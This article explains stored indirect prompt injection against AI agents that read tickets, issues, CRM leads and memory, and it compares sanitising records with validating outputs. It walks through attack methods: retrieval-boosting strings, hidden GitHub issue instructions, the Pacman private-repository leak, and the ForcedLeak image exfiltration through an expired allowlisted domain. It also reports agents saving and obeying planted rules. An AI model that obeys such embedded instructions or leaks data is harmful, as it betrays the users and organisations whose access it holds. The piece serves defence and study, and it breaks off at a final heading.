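# Prompt injections stored in document collections and ticketing systems: sanitising records or validating what agents send out

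## Agents, stored text and indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around large language models. The attacker writes instructions into something that a model will later read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email, a bug report or a support ticket. If the model follows them, the attacker can use whatever access the victim gave it. Such text in a database or document collection is a stored injection, and it can take effect each time a model reads the record. A company can search its records for such text, or leave the records alone and check what the model tries to send out. Which approach works better as records accumulate depends on how these systems read and act.

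### What an agent reads

An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to search records, send messages or edit files. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state over several turns and carries out plans through sequences of actions. The model itself only produces text. An ordinary program checks this text for an agreed format, such as the name of a search function and a customer number, runs the function, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from there.

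A company that sells software subscriptions might use an agent to answer support tickets. When a customer reports a double charge, the program gives the model the company's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the text of the ticket. The model calls one tool to look up the customer's account and another to find out how staff handled similar complaints, then calls a third to email a reply. Someone may or may not read that email before it goes out.

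All of this text goes into the context window, which holds the text the model can draw on when it produces the next token, or word fragment. The model's only other source of information is its training. The window has a fixed maximum size, measured in tokens. Ten years of support tickets will usually not fit, and even if they did, processing them with every question would cost too much.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets round this by fetching only the passages that look relevant. It works in four steps:

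1. Split: a program cuts every document or ticket in the corpus, the collection that the system searches, into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. Index: an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The system stores the vectors.
3. Retrieve: when a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q. The system compares q with the stored vectors, often by cosine similarity, (q · d) / (|q| |d|) for a passage vector d, which reaches 1 when the two point the same way. It keeps the few passages with the highest scores.
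4. Insert: the program pastes those passages into the context window beside the question and the standing instructions, and the model writes its answer.

That similarity score doesn't depend on who wrote the passage. Unless the operator adds a filter for authorship, the system ranks a stranger's ticket the same way it ranks a page of the company's refund manual. If a stranger submits a long ticket about double charges, its text has a fair chance of entering the context window whenever an employee asks about double charges.

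### Instructions and data in one stream

Once the passages are in the model's context window, it cannot reliably tell which text to obey and which only to read. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives the reason in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens."

Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no separate channel for commands. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, and model companies train their models to rank the developer's instructions above everything else. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo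 Alto Networks, credits such training with reducing the known threats "to some extent". But the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Google's Adam Gavish (2026) does not regard indirect prompt injection as a problem that one solves and moves on from.

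Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, replayed 43 real attacks from the code-hosting site GitHub against five current models with mock tools. Four of the models never carried out an injected instruction. The smallest and fastest, gpt-5.6-luna, fully or partly carried out 8 of the 43 (19%). This is concerning because small, fast models are the natural choice for an agent that runs on every incoming item. The results for the other four may overstate their resistance, because each model gave only one response per attack and nobody reworded the attacks that failed.

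In a support desk, instructions and data are hard to separate even for a human reader, because a ticket is data that consists largely of requests the agent is there to act on. Nakibly and Babo found a small example. The owner of a game bot had a coding agent implement feature requests, which the bot filed as GitHub issues on behalf of its users. One user asked for a new command and added, in text that GitHub does not display, that the command should also award the requester a million points and that the agent should hide this from reviewers. The request was in plain English and relied only on the agent treating a user's wishes as a specification.

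The game-bot request is an indirect injection, meaning that the attacker never talks to the model. Nakibly and Babo credit the idea to *Not what you've signed up for*, a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and five co-authors, which described how to compromise real applications through the content they retrieve. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model, such as a customer who tries to talk a live chat assistant into granting a free year. Willison uses the term jailbreaking for talking a model into embarrassing output, and complains that developers who confuse this with prompt injection dismiss both as somebody else's problem.

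For the support desk, the distinction matters mostly because of permissions. A customer in a chat window should have access only to their own account. If the same customer writes a ticket and an employee's agent summarises it the following week, the agent reads the customer's words while holding the employee's access to every account. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

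### The lethal trifecta

Hijacking an agent is not enough to steal data. In June 2025, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the three capabilities that together allow theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

The support-desk agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an exit, each for a good reason. It gets private data by looking up accounts and searching old tickets. The tickets are also untrusted content, since anyone who can find the contact form can write one. The email tool is an exit, meaning a route by which the agent's output can reach an outsider. Email is only the most obvious exit here, and Willison considers the possible exits "almost limitless". If the screen that shows the agent's replies loads images automatically, a reply can contain an image link with a customer's details encoded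 in its address, and the browser sends those details to the attacker's server when it requests the image. An ordinary link can do the same if an employee clicks it.

One tool can provide all three capabilities. Willison's example is an official GitHub connector that could read public issues, read private repositories and publish changes. This combination let a single public issue expose private code. Willison notes that vendors have mostly responded to researchers' reports of such attacks by blocking the route through which data could leave.

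Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft, at least in principle. An agent that cannot see private data has nothing to leak, and one that reads only the company's own manual is not exposed to an attacker's text. A support agent generally needs to read both private data and text from outsiders, so a company has the most room to restrict how the agent sends data out. The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent that follows instructions in a ticket to delete an account or mark a fraudulent refund as approved does damage without sending anything to anyone.

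### Stores that outsiders can write to

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Technique AML.T0093, reproduced in insidejob's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, involves planting malicious prompts in a system that an AI will read later. The entry lists email, shared document services such as OneDrive and Google Drive, ticketing systems such as Jira, and any other public-facing application that accepts text. Public issue trackers and web-to-lead forms (the "contact sales" forms that create a record in a company's customer database) plainly fit this last category.

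| Store | How an outsider's text gets in | Agents likely to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public issue tracker | Anyone with an account files a report or comments on one | Agents that sort issues, review code or write fixes |
| Support tickets | Anyone fills in the contact form or writes to the support address | The support-desk agent, at once or through RAG later |
| Web-to-lead form | A visitor submits a sales enquiry | Agents that research leads and draft follow-ups |
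| Shared documents | An outside partner edits a file, or an employee uploads one they received | Workplace assistants that search the company's files |
| Email | Anyone who has the address sends a message | Assistants that summarise or answer mail |

Attackers can use any of these routes without breaking in, because the stores exist to take in text from strangers. A company that closed them would lose bug reports and customers. The ATLAS entry also includes instructions inside screenshots and invoices, which become readable once software extracts the words from the image. It warns that a planted prompt may stay in place for a long time and affect several users and AI tools.

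The people who write to a store are often not the people whose agents read it, and Nakibly and Babo base their study on this difference. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory page of a code repository, and visitors' agents read it. Issues, however, can be written by anyone and are read by the maintainers' agents, often with credentials that can change the project. Attacks should therefore be concentrated in issues.

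### Injections found in the wild

Hidden attacks on AI agents do appear in public GitHub records, but they are rare. Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request (a proposed code change) created on GitHub from June to September 2026. They added archived activity, including comments, going back to August 2025, for a total of 142.7 million items. They searched these for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to an agent in full. They classified this text with two language models and, after setting aside text from the projects' own templates, reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems. Most were harmless, typically notes that projects had left for their own agents. Forty-three were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and 39 of the 43 were in issues.

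The attacks were better targeted than the low rate suggests. Twenty-four of the 43 attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which means that the attacker had read the project's configuration first. In one attack, from July 2026, a routine-looking bug report to Google's gemini-cli project hid a note telling the agent that looks for duplicate issues to copy its access token to a place from which a later step could leak it. Nineteen attacks sought secrets like this, but more than half sought something other than data. Sixteen tried to put the agent to work for the attacker, and eight tried to dictate its verdict, for example by telling a screening agent to let the issue through.

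The count of 43 may slightly overstate the threat. Eleven of the attacks came from one account, which planted the same bait in its own repositories on a single day. Six sent their data to services that security researchers favour for harmless demonstrations, so some of the attackers may have been hunting for bug bounties. But the census omits attacks written in visible text, and 34 of the attacks it counted were still in place on 10 November 2026.

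On the open web, injections are more numerous and mostly less hostile. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections, found chiefly by scanning 1.2 billion web addresses. Large shares came from site owners who wanted to spoil the output of AI scrapers or forbid the reuse of their content. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and these mainly targeted customer-support agents, the kind of agent that has access to customer records.

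Google's threat intelligence staff ran a similar search, published in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*, and judged the attempts at theft unsophisticated. They also measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. In March 2026, Unit 42 used its telemetry from live websites to describe a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. It knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had got past a deployed ad checker.

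A trade in prompt injections appears to be forming. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported in July 2026 on two live campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler, one of them a payment scam posing as software documentation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, researchers at the security company Proofpoint found injections for PDFs, emails and calendar invites on sale in underground forums for $150 a month.

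All the large counts of stored injections come from public pages, because researchers cannot scan private ticket queues, sales databases and mailboxes. The rate in these private stores, which matter most to a support desk, is therefore unknown. It could well be higher than GitHub's, since there is no public audience to notice an injection in a private ticket, or lower, since attackers cannot look up how the agent works.

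A company that runs such a desk can intervene at several points. Record sanitisation detects, removes or rewrites suspected instructions in stored records. Output validation checks the agent's replies, tool calls and network requests before they take effect. Egress validation is the part of output validation that determines whether data may leave the organisation. A source integrity check establishes who wrote a record, how it arrived and whether it has changed since.

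## How an injection in a data store keeps working until it is removed

Suppose a stranger sends the support desk a ticket about a double charge. Near the end, the stranger includes a line instructing any AI system that reads it to send the customer's details to an outside address. The ticketing system saves the text, and that night an indexing program adds it to the agent's search index. The line has no effect until three weeks later, when an employee asks the agent how colleagues handled duplicate charges. The stranger's passage is one of the five closest matches, so the line enters the context window of the agent, which can open every customer's account.

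Whether the model follows the line or ignores it, the ticket stays as it was, and the agent will probably retrieve the same passage for the next employee who asks about double charges. The stranger doesn't have to do anything more, or even know that an agent has read the ticket.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term retrieval-dependent persistence for an instruction that stays in a document, email or calendar invitation and takes effect when a relevant question causes the agent to retrieve it. Under retrieval-independent persistence, the instruction gets into the agent's own long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories", which the application adds to later conversations whatever their subject. The paper lists 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Seventeen had some form of persistence, none of them from 2023. Of these, nine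 relied on retrieval, six on the agent's memory, one on a code repository and one on a single long session.

### What decides whether the record comes back

If the system returns five passages, the stranger's passage has to score among the top five. That passage also has to contain the instruction. If the indexing program puts the complaint in one passage and the instruction in the next, the agent may retrieve only the harmless complaint.

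In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is for an attacker to get a malicious text retrieved. They took 11 public search collections, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and chose 100 questions from each. For each question, they added one malicious text to the collection and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. An injected instruction on its own never ranked that high in any collection. Many earlier experiments placed the malicious text directly in the model's context, so they could not show whether it would have been retrieved.

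The researchers then put a short string, usually ten tokens long, in front of the instruction. A program found the string by sending thousands of candidates to the embedding model, keeping those that moved the text closest to the question, and generating more like them. This required no access to the embedding model's internals or to the other documents, and cost as little as $0.21 per question. In seven of the 11 collections, five to ten tokens got the text into the top five almost every time. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens to get it there more than 80% of the time.

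The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents answered the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. The researchers measured how well the documents answered by the similarity score of the fifth-best one. In MS MARCO, a collection of web search passages, this score averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A support desk with hundreds of good tickets about double charges is therefore better protected on that subject than on an obscure fault that only two customers have reported, even if it holds millions of tickets about other things.

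The attacker has to anticipate the question, although rewording it lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points in most collections. The attacker also needs a fair idea of which embedding model the company uses. Strings built against an OpenAI model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested, but strings built against a small Qwen model worked on the OpenAI model only 10% of the time. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine vector search with keyword search or re-rank the results with a second model, and either technique might stop the attack.

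On the other hand, their result for bare instructions probably understates the risk from a ticket. The instruction they planted had nothing to do with the question, whereas a ticket that discusses double charges at length is already relevant. In three of their four single-agent tests on a real mailbox from the Enron email archive, copying the user's question in front of the instruction was enough to put the malicious email in the top five every time.

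The mailbox tests also measured how often the full attack succeeded. One email led a team of GPT-4o agents to leak SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to servers, in 80% of trials. With a single GPT-4o agent, the rate was only 2% to 4%. The researchers suspect that the agent that runs code trusts a request from another agent and never sees the email behind it. GPT-4o is an old model, so these theft rates are weak evidence about current agents. The retrieval results should stay relevant longer because they depend on the embedding model.

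An earlier attack, AgentPoison (2024), worked only if the question contained a trigger phrase, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentPoison succeeded at least 80% of the time while poisoning less than 0.1% of stored memories. But someone who writes a support ticket can't choose the words an employee will type, so the newer experiment is closer to the support desk's problem.

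An attacker who can write to the vector database directly can choose an entry's vector, so the entry's text doesn't have to be relevant to a question to be retrieved. In *RAGPoison* (2025), the security company Snyk loaded *Alice in Wonderland*, which the system split into 179 passages, and surrounded each passage's vector with 1,536 malicious entries, or 274,944 in all. The vectors of questions about the book were then closer to a malicious entry than to the book's own passages. Inserting the entries took about 80 seconds. Requiring a login for the database prevents the attack. The attack also can't be made through a contact form, because the sender chooses only the text and the company's own embedding model produces the vector. Gemini 2.5 didn't follow the planted instructions even when they were retrieved, so Snyk used Gemini 2.0.

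### Repeated exposure

Small risks add up when a record stays in place. Suppose the system retrieves the ticket for 10% of queries and the model obeys it on 2% of reads. Each query then has a 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 chance of causing a compromise, or 0.2%. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in 1,000 queries is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 0.86, or about 86%.

A desk that handles 200 queries a day reaches 1,000 in a working week. The 10% and 2% figures are made up, although 2% is within the 0% to 19% range that Nakibly and Babo measured. If the model obeyed only 0.2% of reads, the risk over 1,000 queries would fall to 18%, but it would return to 86% after 10,000. A more resistant model therefore gives the company more time to find the record.

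Treating reads as independent can overstate the risk. A model that gets nearly the same passage with nearly the same question tends to react in the same way. In the extreme case, 2% is the chance that this wording works on this model at all, and the injection then succeeds on either every read or none. The chance of at least one compromise in 1,000 queries is then about 2%, but a company where the injection works would suffer about a hundred compromises.

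In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of a planted instruction were concentrated in a minority of runs. They planted one instruction in an agent's first task and tracked its effect on later tasks, over 93 runs of office, travel, banking and messaging work. With a memory system called Letta, the instruction took effect in 15.3% of later tasks. If each task had been affected independently at that rate, at least 40% of runs would have had an affected task, but only 16.67% did. Letta keeps some memories permanently in the agent's context, which may be why an instruction that took effect once tended to keep working.

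The assumption can also make the risk look too low, because a read that does no damage can make later reads more dangerous. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted malicious rules in the files that two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, consult for standing instructions and preferences. One rule told the agent to install an outdated software package with known security holes. GPT-5.2 almost never ran the installation, but it also didn't recognise the rule as malicious. In one case it moved the rule to a more trusted file, which Codex loads at the start of every session.

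A successful attack can also make the next one more likely to succeed. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a rule to add key-stealing code to new files in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second sessions. The researchers attribute the increase to Haiku finding its own earlier code and becoming less suspicious. This increases the number of compromises but not the chance of a first one. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 30% to 0%. Each figure is based on ten trials, so only the large differences mean much.

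To get a realistic estimate, a company would have to test the same record with many differently worded questions on each model it uses, and repeat the tests whenever it changes models.

### How one record becomes many

By the time somebody notices the ticket, its text may be in several other places. Indexing programs often split text into overlapping passages, so one sentence can appear in two of them. A company with separate search indexes for support and sales may have the ticket in both. Applications also save answers to common questions and serve them again without rechecking the source.

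Another kind of cache can preserve an instruction's influence after its text has been discarded. The software that runs a language model saves time by keeping a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) describes an attack in which the system discards the malicious text but reuses cached results that the text had shaped, so a search for the original words would find nothing.

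The agent may also copy the injection when it summarises a long ticket for the next shift or quotes the customer in a reply, and the indexing program then picks up the copy. The copy's author is the company's own agent, so a filter that excludes text from outsiders would let it through. Brodt and colleagues give the example of Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024. It made email assistants include the malicious text in outgoing messages, which the recipients' assistants then stored.

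*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists four ways text can get into an agent's memory. Someone may ask the agent to remember something, its standing instructions may tell it to take notes, the software may compress a long conversation to save space, or the agent may turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sketch how the last of these could go wrong on a support desk. While working on one ticket, an agent reads a poisoned troubleshooting page and saves a note about what worked. Days later it applies the note to a different customer's ticket and sends part of that ticket to the attacker.

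That case is hypothetical, but the paper also includes experiments. After 300 tasks that exposed an agent to the attack, its memory held about 240 copies of the malicious text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. Copying can also destroy an instruction. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent saved raw transcripts, but 15% or less when it condensed its experiences before saving them.

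In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), Huang, Zhang and Jia measured whether agents save an injected instruction and whether they later follow it. A user gives an agent a document containing a quiz question and a hidden request to remember a rule, such as inviting the attacker's account to every new calendar event. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, running on DeepSeek and Qwen models.

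| Share of trials | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the rule to memory | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| Agent followed the saved rule in a new session | 55.5% | 81.7% |

Five harmless tasks in between did not reliably weaken the rule. The researchers also added a reminder to the prompt that told the agent not to save rules from outside sources and to ask before acting on saved ones. In the calendar test, the reminder kept nearly all the rules in images and PDFs out of memory, but stopped far fewer of those in plain text. Once a rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference, and the agents still followed the rule about 97% of the time.

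Gadgil and colleagues had less success getting agents to overwrite their own files, though they tried this only in an early exploration. They used Claude and GPT models, which may be more resistant. The files also differ, and an agent may protect its standing instructions more carefully than its notes on a user's preferences.

An instruction stored in memory may not be retrieved every time, because many memory systems search their contents much as RAG does. Brodt and colleagues nevertheless describe this kind of persistence as guaranteed. In *MemoryDojo*, four of the five systems stored the planted instruction almost every time. Of these four, A-MEM retrieved it in 90% of later tasks and Graphiti in only 33%. Ordinary memories also compete with the planted one. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's agent never acted on the instruction in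 a later task, but Memora's agent still did so at least once in 45% of runs.

### Refused but still stored

A model can recognise an injection and refuse to follow it, but still leave it in place for the next reader. In Gadgil and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in every trial to follow a rule that would have exposed the user's SSH key, but in the tests that ran over several sessions, the rule was always still in the file at the end. When the rule was to recommend a particular credit card, Opus typically warned the user, suggested deleting the lines and asked for permission. Asking is sensible when the files belong to someone else, but when an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to give permission.

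The next reader may be a cheaper model. Haiku 4.5 obeyed the SSH-key rule in 80% of single-session trials, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 more often dealt with the problem themselves. After the rule had passed through several sessions, it survived in none of GPT-5.2's trials and 20% of GPT-5.5's.

Some agents save a rule before they act on it. In Huang and colleagues' study, Claude Code running on Qwen3-Max leaked data in only 6.4% of the sessions in which it first read the rule, but it saved the rule in 61.7% of them and followed it in 70% of later-session trials. This combination would have looked fairly safe in a test that only checks whether the agent misbehaves on first reading.

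For the support desk, a refusal should therefore raise an alert. If the agent ignores the line in the double-charge ticket and answers the employee's question normally, the company doesn't learn about the injection, and the ticket remains in the index.

### What removal takes

To remove the injection, the company has to find the source record, delete it, rebuild the index, trace the copies and review what agents did after reading it.

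The search for an injected record usually starts from a symptom, such as a strange reply or an unexpected web request. RAGForensics, a tool described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), starts from the question that produced a wrong answer. It retrieves the passages again, uses a language model to pick out those responsible, and repeats this until the top results are clean. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) points out that somebody has to doubt the answer first. Detectors that scan the whole store can be used before an injection has affected anyone. Staff who open a ticket themselves will miss an injected instruction if its text is hidden.

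Deletion is simple if the whole ticket is fake. If it also contains a genuine complaint, someone has to cut out only the injected instruction. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) notes that most tracing tools identify whole passages or documents, so operators end up removing too much or too little. Investigators will want a copy of the original, kept where no agent can search it. If the ticket came from a mailbox or a partner's system, staff need to delete it there too, or the next synchronisation may bring it back.

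Deleting the ticket may not remove its passages from the vector database, and agents can keep retrieving them until they are removed. The company can delete those entries individually, but rebuilding the index from the cleaned records is safer. It also removes entries that never had a source record, like the ones Snyk inserted.

Copies in summaries and memory are harder to find, since they may express the instruction in different words. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that recovery depends on records that link each piece of evidence to the memories, tool calls and actions that came from it. A company has to start keeping such records before an incident. *memorywire* (2026) offers some evidence that they help. It compared seven ways of cleaning a memory store that contained 30 poisoned entries, with scores that rewarded removing the poison, keeping everything else and preventing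 the poison's return. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. Detectors of suspicious content scored 0.036, largely because they looked for injected commands and leaked secrets, while the poison consisted of plausible falsehoods. The source labels come from the researchers' own format, so they have an interest in this result.

Another option is to ask the agent to clean up its own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, tried this with 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, without telling the agents what to look for. The agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but they also kept all the harmless memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1% of cases. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends testing after any cleanup whether the malicious content still influences the agent,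 since this isn't ruled out when one visible record disappears. The support desk could ask its agent about double charges again, in several wordings, and check what it retrieves and does.

The last job is to review every session in which an agent read the ticket or a copy of it, and check the emails, record changes and web requests that followed. Software gives little help with this so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Staff can restore an altered customer record from a backup, but they can't take back an email, and a stolen access token may keep working until someone revokes it.

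## Two demonstrated attacks: a public GitHub issue and a Salesforce lead

Researchers have carried out complete attacks with stored injections on two widely used products. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an issue on GitHub made an agent publish its owner's private information. Two other security companies, Noma in September 2025 and Zenity in September 2026, showed that an attacker could use a sales enquiry to extract customer data from Salesforce. The researchers used their own accounts and test systems, and none of the published reports describes a theft from a real victim. All three companies sell protection for AI agents, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. However, Salesforce changed its product after both reports about it, so at least its flaws were real.

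### The GitHub issue

The GitHub attack affects people who connect an agent to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent list issues, read files and open pull requests. The agent uses the owner's credentials, so it can read private repositories as well as public ones unless the owner has restricted those credentials.

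Two researchers at Invariant Labs, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game. The account also had several private repositories with personal projects and details about the owner. The attack then took five steps:

1. The attacker files an issue on the Pacman repository, as any GitHub user can, and includes instructions for an agent.
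2. The owner asks an agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent fetches the issues through the MCP server, and the attacker's text enters its context window.
4. The agent follows the instructions and reads the owner's private repositories.
5. The agent opens a pull request on the Pacman repository that contains what it found. The repository is public, so anyone can read it.

The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. The researchers called their text an "About The Author" injection, which suggests that it looked like a request to credit the game's author. GitHub's secret scanning, which looks for leaked credentials such as access keys, isn't designed to catch facts like these.

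The attacker didn't need a server to collect the data, because the injection entered through the public repository and the agent posted the data there too. A list of permitted web domains would not have helped, since every request the agent made went to GitHub. An owner who looked at the pull requests would have seen the theft, but by then the attacker could have copied the data.

Getting the text in front of the model was easier than in the RAG experiments by Chang and colleagues, where a planted text had to outrank thousands of others. Here the owner asked for the open issues, and the tool returned the malicious one because it was open, whether or not its wording resembled anyone's question. The tool would return it again each time the owner made the same request, until somebody closed or deleted it.

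The owner had some chance to stop the attack, because Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. At least two of the calls, one to read a private repository and one to open a public pull request, went well beyond looking at issues. But Invariant Labs noted, without giving a figure, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. If someone permanently approves a file-reading tool while working on a public project, that approval can also cover files in a private one.

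With "Always Allow", the attack is zero-click, which means the owner only has to use the agent normally, without clicking or approving anything else. The default setting requires the owner to approve each call, but an owner who has just approved several harmless calls may well approve the next one without reading it.

The model was Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had released that month. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner took its failure as evidence that safety training isn't enough, because the people who train a model can't anticipate the security requirements of every organisation that uses it. They described their injection as relatively simple and said many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed it, but they didn't name the detectors, give detection rates or report how often the attack worked.

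This is weak evidence about today's models, since most of the ones Nakibly and Babo tested resisted every real injection from GitHub. But the lethal trifecta made the theft possible, and any agent that has it is exposed, regardless of the model's age or the application it runs in.

### Why a server patch could not fix it

Earlier attacks on MCP, known as tool poisoning, depended on a malicious tool. In the Pacman demonstration, every tool was genuine and worked as intended, and the harm came from the sequence in which the agent used them. Invariant Labs called such a sequence a toxic agent flow and argued that GitHub could not prevent it by patching the MCP server, because the server's code had no flaw.

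The server received a valid request to read a private repository, then a valid request to open a pull request. It had no access to the conversation between the owner and the agent, so it couldn't determine whether the owner or a stranger's issue had prompted either request. Blocking every such combination would also block legitimate work, such as moving code from a private project to a public one.

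The program that runs the agent is better placed to intervene because it handles the user's request, the issue text and every tool call. The researchers recommended restrictions there, such as limiting each session to one repository. Their company, whose automated scanner found the vulnerability, sells a product that can enforce this limit.

Restricting the agent's credentials would also have prevented this leak. If the owner's access token had covered only the Pacman repository, the agent would have had nothing private to publish. The researchers accepted that token permissions offer some protection, but considered them too rigid for agents that need to do varied work. That objection is fair for a developer who moves between projects all day, but less convincing for an agent that only sorts issues on one public repository.

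Around the same time, the security company Legit Security reported a similar vulnerability in GitLab Duo, the AI assistant of the rival code host GitLab.

### ForcedLeak: a sales enquiry and a $5 domain

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers, prospects and deals. A prospect's record, called a lead, often comes from a web-to-lead form on the company's website or at a trade show. Employees can then ask an agent built on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, to look up the lead and draft a reply.

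Noma found that an outsider could use such a form to steal CRM data, and named the attack ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity of 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the security industry's scale for ranking vulnerabilities. Noma's report, which the forum user Nytro (2025) reposted in *ForcedLeak*, explains how the researchers built the attack.

The researchers first looked for a field in the Salesforce lead form that was long enough to hold instructions. The first name and company fields allowed 40 characters each, and the surname and email fields allowed 80 each. The description field allowed 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words of English.

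Next, the researchers wrote a request that an employee might plausibly make, asking the agent to check a lead by name, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. When they sent it, the agent opened the lead, and the planted text entered its context window. The agent followed that text, looking up the email addresses of the company's leads and adding an image to the end of its reply with the email addresses encoded in the image's web address. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the email addresses to a server that Noma had set up to record incoming traffic.

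Reviewing the draft email before sending it would not have prevented the theft, because the data left as soon as the reply appeared on screen. The employee might have noticed something odd in the reply, but only afterwards.

Salesforce's pages come with a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains the browser may load images from. This policy should have blocked the image, but the registration of one of the 22 listed domains had expired. Noma bought that domain for $5, and the browser then accepted images from Noma's server.

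Noma considered this the critical step and said that theft would have been impossible without a way round the policy. The expired domain may not have been the only way round it, because the list also included the domains of two hosting services on which anyone can open an account. The protection an allowlist gives depends on who controls each listed domain today, so somebody has to keep checking the entries after approving them.

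### How much the demonstration depended on the query

The employee had told the agent to answer the lead's questions. Noma had phrased part of the planted text as questions, so an agent that answered them was partly doing what the employee asked, much like the game bot's coding agent.

Noma called its wording a standard business request, and many sales staff would write something similar. But that wording was the final, optimised version, and Noma didn't report how well the attack worked with a more neutral request, such as one for a summary of the lead. The published result therefore shows that the attack was possible, but gives little idea of how often it would have worked in a real sales team.

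The report lists four weaknesses behind the attack:

- Agentforce accepted questions outside its intended subject.
- Salesforce did too little to sanitise the form's fields.
- The image policy was too permissive.
- Attackers could predict what employees would ask.

The evidence for the first is that Agentforce correctly answered a question about what colour red and yellow make. The first probably mattered least, because looking up leads' email addresses is ordinary work for a sales agent, so a rule confining Agentforce to sales would not have prevented the theft. A company can't readily change the fourth, since employees will keep asking about new leads.

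Noma also warned that an attacker could have reached sales forecasts, internal communications and years of customer history, but its demonstration extracted only the leads' email addresses. The data an attacker could have taken beyond that would have depended on each customer's setup and its agents' permissions.

Before ForcedLeak, researchers from Zenity had shown at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 that attackers could plant instructions through Salesforce's web-to-case form and email-to-case, which turn customers' complaints into support records. When a later query brought one of these records into the context of Salesforce's Einstein assistant, the instructions could make the assistant corrupt or alter CRM data. The damage happened inside the database, so the attack didn't need to send any data out.

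The theft in Noma's attack, however, followed a familiar pattern. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison called it a "classic lethal trifecta image exfiltration bug".

### Salesforce's first fix

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain. It also began enforcing Trusted URLs for Agentforce on 8 September, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. This feature is meant to stop an agent's output from sending data to any web address that isn't on an allowlist.

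Fixing the expired domain alone would have been quick, but another bad entry in the image policy could have made the same attack possible again. Trusted URLs added a second check on the links and images in the agent's output.

Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs six weeks after Noma reported the flaw, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. Because the patch did not remove malicious leads already in the system, Noma also told customers to audit their existing leads and sanitise data from untrusted sources. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes only what attackers could have done, though its headline could suggest that data was stolen.

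### SalesBleed: the same form a year later

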